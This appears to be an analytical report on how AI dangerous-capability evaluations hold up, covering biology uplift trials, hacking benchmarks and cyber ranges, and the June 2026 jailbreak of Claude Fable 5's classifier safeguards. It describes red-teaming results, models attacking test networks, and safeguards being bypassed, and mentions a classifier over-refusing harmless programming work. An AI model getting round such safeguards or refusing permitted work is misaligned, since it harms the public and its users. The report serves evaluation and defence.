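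The individual tasks give some evidence that the models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the model group. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, and a very large average benefit on such tasks is unlikely.

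### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique. Participants also made limited use of the models. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

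A later analysis points to the models' own mistakes. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, which people can do entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the laboratory stage was about 41%. Rodriguez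 and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with the right materials and method.

A written benchmark with the right questions could have caught the models' wrong answers to a problem on paper before anyone entered a laboratory. If practical skill had been the only obstacle, no written test could have revealed it. The analysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

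Some newer benchmarks ask for complete plans. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on designing DNA experiments from start to finish. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol, and it failed 14 of the 50 in all ten attempts. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge, but they failed to make checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely. A reader would expect much less help for a novice from a model that scores 27% than from one outscoring 94% of virologists, and judging by the Active Site trial, the 27% score is probably the better guide. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of benchmark with a trial of the same models.

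### Larger gains on paper

Studies in which people work only at a computer have found bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

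The multiple makes the change in ability sound larger than it was. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at roughly 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were still wrong. As in the Oxford trial, the models alone often did better than the people using them. Because the problems came from benchmarks, the study shows that people using a model can reproduce a good part of its benchmark performance, but it doesn't show what they could then do in a laboratory.

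The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this study with the Active Site trial. It suggests that uplift (how much better people do with a model than without one) may be substantially greater for digital work than for physical work.

Uplift in written planning also seems to have grown. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two planning trials from 2024 found no significant uplift, but a later trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 found that people scored 2.53 times as high with the model.

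To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to plan a difficult piece of virology. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. People using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 in a previous trial of the still older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 trial gave people four days instead of three, and such differences in average errors are hard to interpret with groups of about ten.

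Developers sometimes draw strong conclusions from groups that small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial with 20 people, ten using the company's new model Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a model from another developer. The result was one input to Reflection's assessment of the biological risk of releasing Beam. Reflection reported that the study was not statistically significant and included a large outlier, yet it concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Since all 20 people had a model, comparing the two groups could show only whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3. The conclusion that neither model gives material uplift would have to rest on how poor the plans were.

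The strongest evidence that models help novices with more than written work comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which a few novices succeeded with a model and about as many succeeded without one. Attributing the success of the institute's novices to the model would require knowing how many of them would have failed without it.

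### A trial in place of the harm

Researchers could later compare a trial of health advice with what happens to patients. They have no such outcome for biological weapons, because no one is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with a pathogen made with an AI model's help.

We can infer little about the risk from the absence of attacks. By the same arithmetic that applies to clean test results, three years without an attack rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 63%, and far smaller probabilities would still be alarming. Researchers therefore have to judge a benchmark by how well it predicts the results of a trial like Active Site's, even though those results are themselves only a forecast of real attacks.

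To quantify that second forecast, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters, before the results came out, how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters' median was 0.7% for an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without.

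They therefore treated the trial as relevant to the danger, but expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to only roughly double the risk. This seems reasonable, since an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, and many outbreaks would not involve a novice or a model. However, most of them had just overestimated the trial's result, and no one can check their estimates of the risk by waiting, because at 0.3% a year such an outbreak would happen about once in 330 years.

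The trial may have been easier or harder than a real attempt. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants could work only during the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, and they were ordinary students rather than people determined to succeed. An average over 77 students is also little guide to what the most capable one in a thousand could do, and those people may matter most for a rare catastrophe.

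Researchers could test, without working on weapons, whether trial results hold in real laboratories. If models help novices with laboratory work as much as a trial suggests, students who use them should also progress faster in ordinary university laboratory courses. This test would not show whether the results also hold for attacks.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They describe the choice as an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

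Part of the case for acting early is that trials and safeguards both take a long time. According to METR's account of the Active Site trial, written by one of the people who ran it, a team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Good filters also take months to build. If a developer waits for a trial to show danger before it starts building them, the dangerous model will either be in use or have its release on hold in the meantime.

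Advocates of precaution also doubt that inexperience will keep novices from succeeding. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, and that the simplest routes to misuse require little more. The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, many more than the researchers had expected, but very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

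Sceptics can reply that the trial's conditions favoured the models. Their filters were removed and participants had a laboratory that a real attacker would have to find or build, yet the effect on the main measure was still too small to detect. In Anthropic's trial, even biologists with PhDs did not produce a plan free of fatal errors. Filters also hinder research by blocking legitimate scientific questions, and they will hinder it more as models become more useful to scientists.

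The sceptics have the stronger argument about what scores mean. A risk estimate made in 2025 from the virology scores alone would probably have been too high. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with only basic technical training make known weapons. MCNAIR asks for more trials with people.

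A benchmark can guide precautionary safeguards without forecasting harm accurately, as long as its low scores are trustworthy. A high score is a reason to protect the model while someone runs a better test. METR proposes trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows they are too weak. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, outsiders can keep using their copies without any new safeguards, so the better test would have to come before release.

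## Hacking ability that was found only after release

Low scores on hacking tests are hard to trust, because a model that fails might succeed with different prompts or tools, more computing time or more attempts. Researchers therefore treat these scores as lower bounds on the model's ability.

Allowing more attempts can, by itself, make a model much more likely to succeed at least once. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 8% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts.

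Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found them all. They allow an exception, in principle, for misuse by people, because a developer then needs to know only what attackers could get the model to do. If testers who are better at this than the attackers cannot get the model to do something harmful, it is probably safe in that respect. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions without safety training or by fine-tuning the model for the task. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests are thorough enough, and they think testers might not match a well-resourced state. Publishing a model's weights would give attackers nearly the same advantages as the testers.

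### The same model with better tools

An early example is *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests that Meta researchers introduced in April 2024. Some of the tests measured whether models could exploit flaws in short programs. Software generated most of these programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, for example, a model had to supply an input too long for the memory set aside for it, so that the excess overwrote a neighbouring value. Most models did not fully solve the exploitation tests, and the researchers concluded that models needed further work before they could write exploits on their own.

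Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, objected that Meta's format was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with only the answer. It could not reason in writing, run the program or fix an answer that was almost right. Their own system, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, look through the code, run calculations and watch what the program did with a given input. Naptime also checked each solution automatically, so the model could start again several times without a person judging every attempt.

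GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had already released, improved greatly:

| Test and set-up | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Google's reported twentyfold rise compares the perfect score of 1.00 with the 0.05 that Meta had published for buffer overflows. More attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score only to 0.20, and every success was partial. Better tools accounted for most of the improvement in these tests. In the advanced tests, where Google had also made crashes easier to detect for both set-ups, the tools hardly helped on the first attempt but became valuable with repeated attempts.

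Small changes to the test setup raised other models' scores. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its buffer overflow score from 0.26 to 0.72. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 steps per attempt instead of 16 raised its score on the advanced tests from about 0.6 to 0.76.

The benchmark also overstated ability on some tests. Some of the advanced programs contained an unintended shortcut that made them easy to crash, and when Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

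Despite the higher scores, Glazunov and Brand largely agreed with Meta about the practical risk at the time. They thought models needed to improve substantially before affecting security researchers' daily work. Each test program was certain to contain a flaw, and the model always reached it in the same way, whereas a researcher facing a large system first has to work out where to look. Meta scored GPT-4 Turbo far below its actual ability, but may still have been right about how useful the model was to attackers at the time.

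That judgement soon needed revising. Later in 2024, Google's successor to Naptime, Big Sleep, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite. It found the flaw early enough to be fixed before the affected version came out (Willison, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*). The same model had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt.

### Gains without retraining

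Naptime improved a model's results without changing the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, estimated the size of such gains more generally. It reviewed methods such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. Most of them improved results as much as using more than five times the computing power in training would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. These figures come from published benchmark results on different tasks, so they do not measure how much a given method would add to hacking ability. But they suggest that a developer who tests a model without such methods may be testing something much less capable than what users will have a year later.

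Outsiders can also discover more of a model's abilities without elaborate tools. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 after judging that it fell below the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The following month, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that he had used it to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. He gave the model only code and prompts, and ran it many times. In a trial on a flaw he already knew about, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts.

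Heelan's discovery does not prove OpenAI's rating wrong. The "High" threshold was for models that could automate attacks or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, whereas Heelan chose the code himself and had to sort real findings from false alarms. But a reader of the system card could easily have taken "below the threshold" to mean that o3 was of little use for such work, when it was clearly of some use to a skilled person.

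Tools still matter for newer models. In a 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models at breaking into a network, scoring 13 while Claude Mythos scored 80. The company then paired Sonnet 5 with attack software, which changed the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen has a reason to stress the danger because it urges more American investment in offensive AI, but its result fits what happened with Naptime.

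This gap may narrow as models improve. Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might depend less on such help, and an unnamed source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos finds more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their output, so a model that needs less expert prompting can still achieve more with it.

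### Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview was about whether Anthropic had claimed too much. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

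The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. But these tasks test skills one at a time. Ghanem (2025) had explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they were too simple and took too little account of defensive monitoring, so AISI was building simulated networks called cyber ranges.

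In one such range, The Last Ones, taking over a small company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

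*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and an industrial range called Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. A small improvement at each step could be enough to double the success rate on The Last Ones. If all 32 steps had to succeed in turn, with the same chance at each, raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the overall rate from 30% to 60%. Testers might miss such a small improvement in a single task, even though it can decide whether a long attack works.

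The two versions also explain part of the dispute over the model's ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence after sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger April version. Some benchmarks were also nearly solved, so the better model had little room to score higher.

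Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them on exploiting known flaws, and found that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Two of the benchmarks that contributed most to the April version's lead were ExploitBench, which leaves a browser engine's standard protections on, and ExploitGym, which turns such protections off. The lead therefore doesn't come only from attacks on unprotected software, although neither benchmark includes a person trying to stop the attack.

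Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million of free use, and a search on that scale would have found more flaws even with an older model. A fair comparison would give the two models the same code and budget.

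The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is limited evidence that they can discover flaws, because recognising a flaw someone else has found may be much easier. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It may also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

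Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Those advantages could matter a good deal, because people have to check a model's findings.

None of this showed what Mythos Preview could do against a well-defended company. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered, and declined to say whether the model could attack better-defended ones.

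### A network with no planted way in

AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route for an attacker. As in a real network, there is therefore no guarantee that an attack is possible.

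*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started with access to the network but no login details for its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

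The model succeeded in all 12 independent runs, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78% on this network. The runs don't show how many other networks it could break into. To estimate that, AISI would have to test it on many networks of different designs.

The security firm Irregular tested the same two generations of models on 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large improvement, but a less dramatic one than Zero Energy alone would suggest, where one model seemed able to do everything and the other nothing. A single range with one final goal can show that a model has passed a certain point, but it is a poor measure of how far apart two models are.

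Several conditions in Zero Energy favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could get them to do. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had also switched off one family of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

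Other conditions could have made the task harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no users for an attacker to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that companies tend to accumulate. No human expert steered the models, and AISI says that steering, better tools or a larger budget could each have improved the results. The router error may not be a flaw in the test, because real networks contain configuration errors too. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most companies rely on, and it is unclear whether including them would have helped or hindered the models.

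The results show that both models can get past automated defences, which The Last Ones lacked, but not how they would fare against people who respond to alerts.

### Attacks that nobody can see

A test understates what a model can do when elicitation is weak and overstates it when the targets are undefended. A test can have both faults, as Zero Energy probably does, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. How much each fault matters depends on the kind of attack.

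An attacker looking for flaws in published software can work on a private copy, where nobody sees the failed attempts. A model that succeeds 8% of the time is therefore nearly as useful as one that always succeeds, if the attacker can afford many attempts and can tell which ones worked. A test of this ability can be realistic without defenders, but testers need to try as hard as an attacker would. A low score after a few attempts with a plain prompt is weak evidence of safety.

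On a monitored network, however, a failed attempt to break in may set off an alarm, and the defenders can then shut the attacker out and fix the weakness. Repeated attempts then add much less to the chance of success than the simple formula implies. For these attacks, a high score on an unmonitored test range may well overstate the danger to a company with a good security team.

The Last Ones does not necessarily overstate the danger to organisations that neglect basic security, because it may imitate their systems fairly well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

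Testers could reduce both errors by varying the test conditions instead of publishing one score. They could report how the success rate rises with computing time, attempts and expert help, and whether it is still rising when the budget runs out. They could also repeat the attack with defenders present and record how often the model succeeds before anyone stops it. AISI said in April that it planned to test against active monitoring and real-time response. Until someone publishes such results for the current models, a company may learn more from the hours its security staff work than from the score. If they are away from Friday evening to Monday morning, even a run of 42.6 hours, which is typical for GPT-6 Astra, would finish before anyone read an alert if it started when they left.

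## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

A developer can release a model that is very good at hacking if its safeguards keep the public from using that ability. The decision to release then depends on tests of those safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on this basis on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it shut off access because of a US government order over a reported jailbreak.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave to a small group of vetted partners. Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. For hacking, a quick check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

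### What Anthropic said before the launch

Anthropic reported in its launch post that an external bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also said that AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing. The company thought that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

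The system card shows who did the testing and on what:

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
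| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | Jailbreaks for several tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |

The 1,000 hours were therefore spent on a stand-in for Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that figure from about 100,000 attempts. At the same pace, the 2,000 submissions in the private contest would represent only about 20 hours on Fable 5 itself. Contestants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, as a real attacker might.

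There was stronger evidence that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than earlier models. The automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked on Fable 5.

Anthropic also made two predictions in the card that could be checked against later events. It expected the classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and it concluded that Fable 5 would give people no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8.

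### Withdrawal and return

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

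According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, describes running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute until it stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

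Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

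### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. How serious this was depends on what the classifiers were supposed to block.

Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk "dual use" work, which both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing exploits. They are meant to allow benign work such as debugging. The fourth category, low-risk dual use, includes finding flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow much of this work but blocks a large part of it as a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers should still block a harmful request that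 they rate as slightly safer than it is.

A wider margin catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless sessions. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, and said at launch that its classifiers, including those for other subjects, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they intervened in exactly 5%, and one session in 10,000 was a real attempted attack, then 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions would be harmless even if the classifiers caught every attack.

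Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a response that the classifier should have blocked, but the response falls inside the margin or just beyond it and is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous output, while a universal jailbreak makes a whole class of dangerous outputs possible.

Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. That classification fits the search for flaws but is harder to justify for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk work and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code counts as minor only if judged by how much it would help an attacker, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

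### The dispute over how serious it was

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter to Anthropic of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The administration believed the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

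Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything.

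Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had exposed no capability that other models lacked. The company gave the same problems to other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi agreed that there had been no real jailbreak, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

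Anthropic's interpretation of what the report demonstrated is more convincing, because nothing in the public accounts shows the technique producing work that only a Mythos-class model could do. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

But a comparison with weaker models shows only that they could have produced these outputs, not what the same technique would have produced on harder targets. AISI's testers had also started with answers to single questions, and within about two days they were getting some steps of longer attacks. With a model this capable, officials had some reason to worry about where a small gap might lead and to investigate quickly, but they didn't have proof that the danger already existed.

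### How the forecasts turned out

Anthropic was right that people would find some jailbreaks, but that was almost certain to happen. The prediction that Fable 5 would help hackers no more than Opus 4.8 could more easily have been wrong. The Amazon evidence supports it, since Opus 4.8 could do the same work.

The prediction that the classifiers would hold for several days is hard to judge because Anthropic did not define "hold". If an answer to one harmful question counts as a failure, AISI disproved it before launch, within a few hours. If only a universal jailbreak for long, complex attacks counts, AISI had not found one after about two days, and Anthropic knew of none by 30 June.

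In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it still had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5. This is a weaker claim than saying that no universal jailbreak exists, because the company describes a critical jailbreak as both universal and easy to discover and use. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to develop might not qualify.

The public also had only a little over three days to test Fable 5's original safeguards before the suspension. The model returned with a new classifier, so nobody can now know how long the original safeguards would have lasted.

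At least one other public claim of a jailbreak appeared in those first days. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous. The review is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker skilled enough to get past the classifiers might also escape it.

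### Grading jailbreaks instead of counting them

Fable 5 was jailbroken, as was nearly every other model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from security researchers. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. A yes-or-no measure would count all three models as jailbroken and would not show the fall of more than 90% from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.

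A count is more informative but doesn't measure how harmful each jailbreak is. One that produces working ransomware matters more than eleven that produce rude jokes. The suspension also cut 0DIN's testing short, so its count of 11 is a minimum.

The answer also depends on the developer's rules, which change. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets anyone search source code for flaws, so most of what Amazon reported in June might no longer count as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows. Anthropic may be right, but it is deciding what counts as a failure of its own safeguards.

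After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** for how many different attacks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
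- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but may not lower it.

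If, as Anthropic said, weaker models could do the same, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0. The administration held that the capability gain was very large. Using the scale would not have settled the argument, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about the first score and could test it by trying the technique on problems that weaker models cannot solve.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic cites Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A researcher comparing forecasts with outcomes would need to score each jailbreak against the tools that existed when someone first used it, because otherwise old jailbreaks will look harmless.

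### A thousand hours against the public

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. They needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

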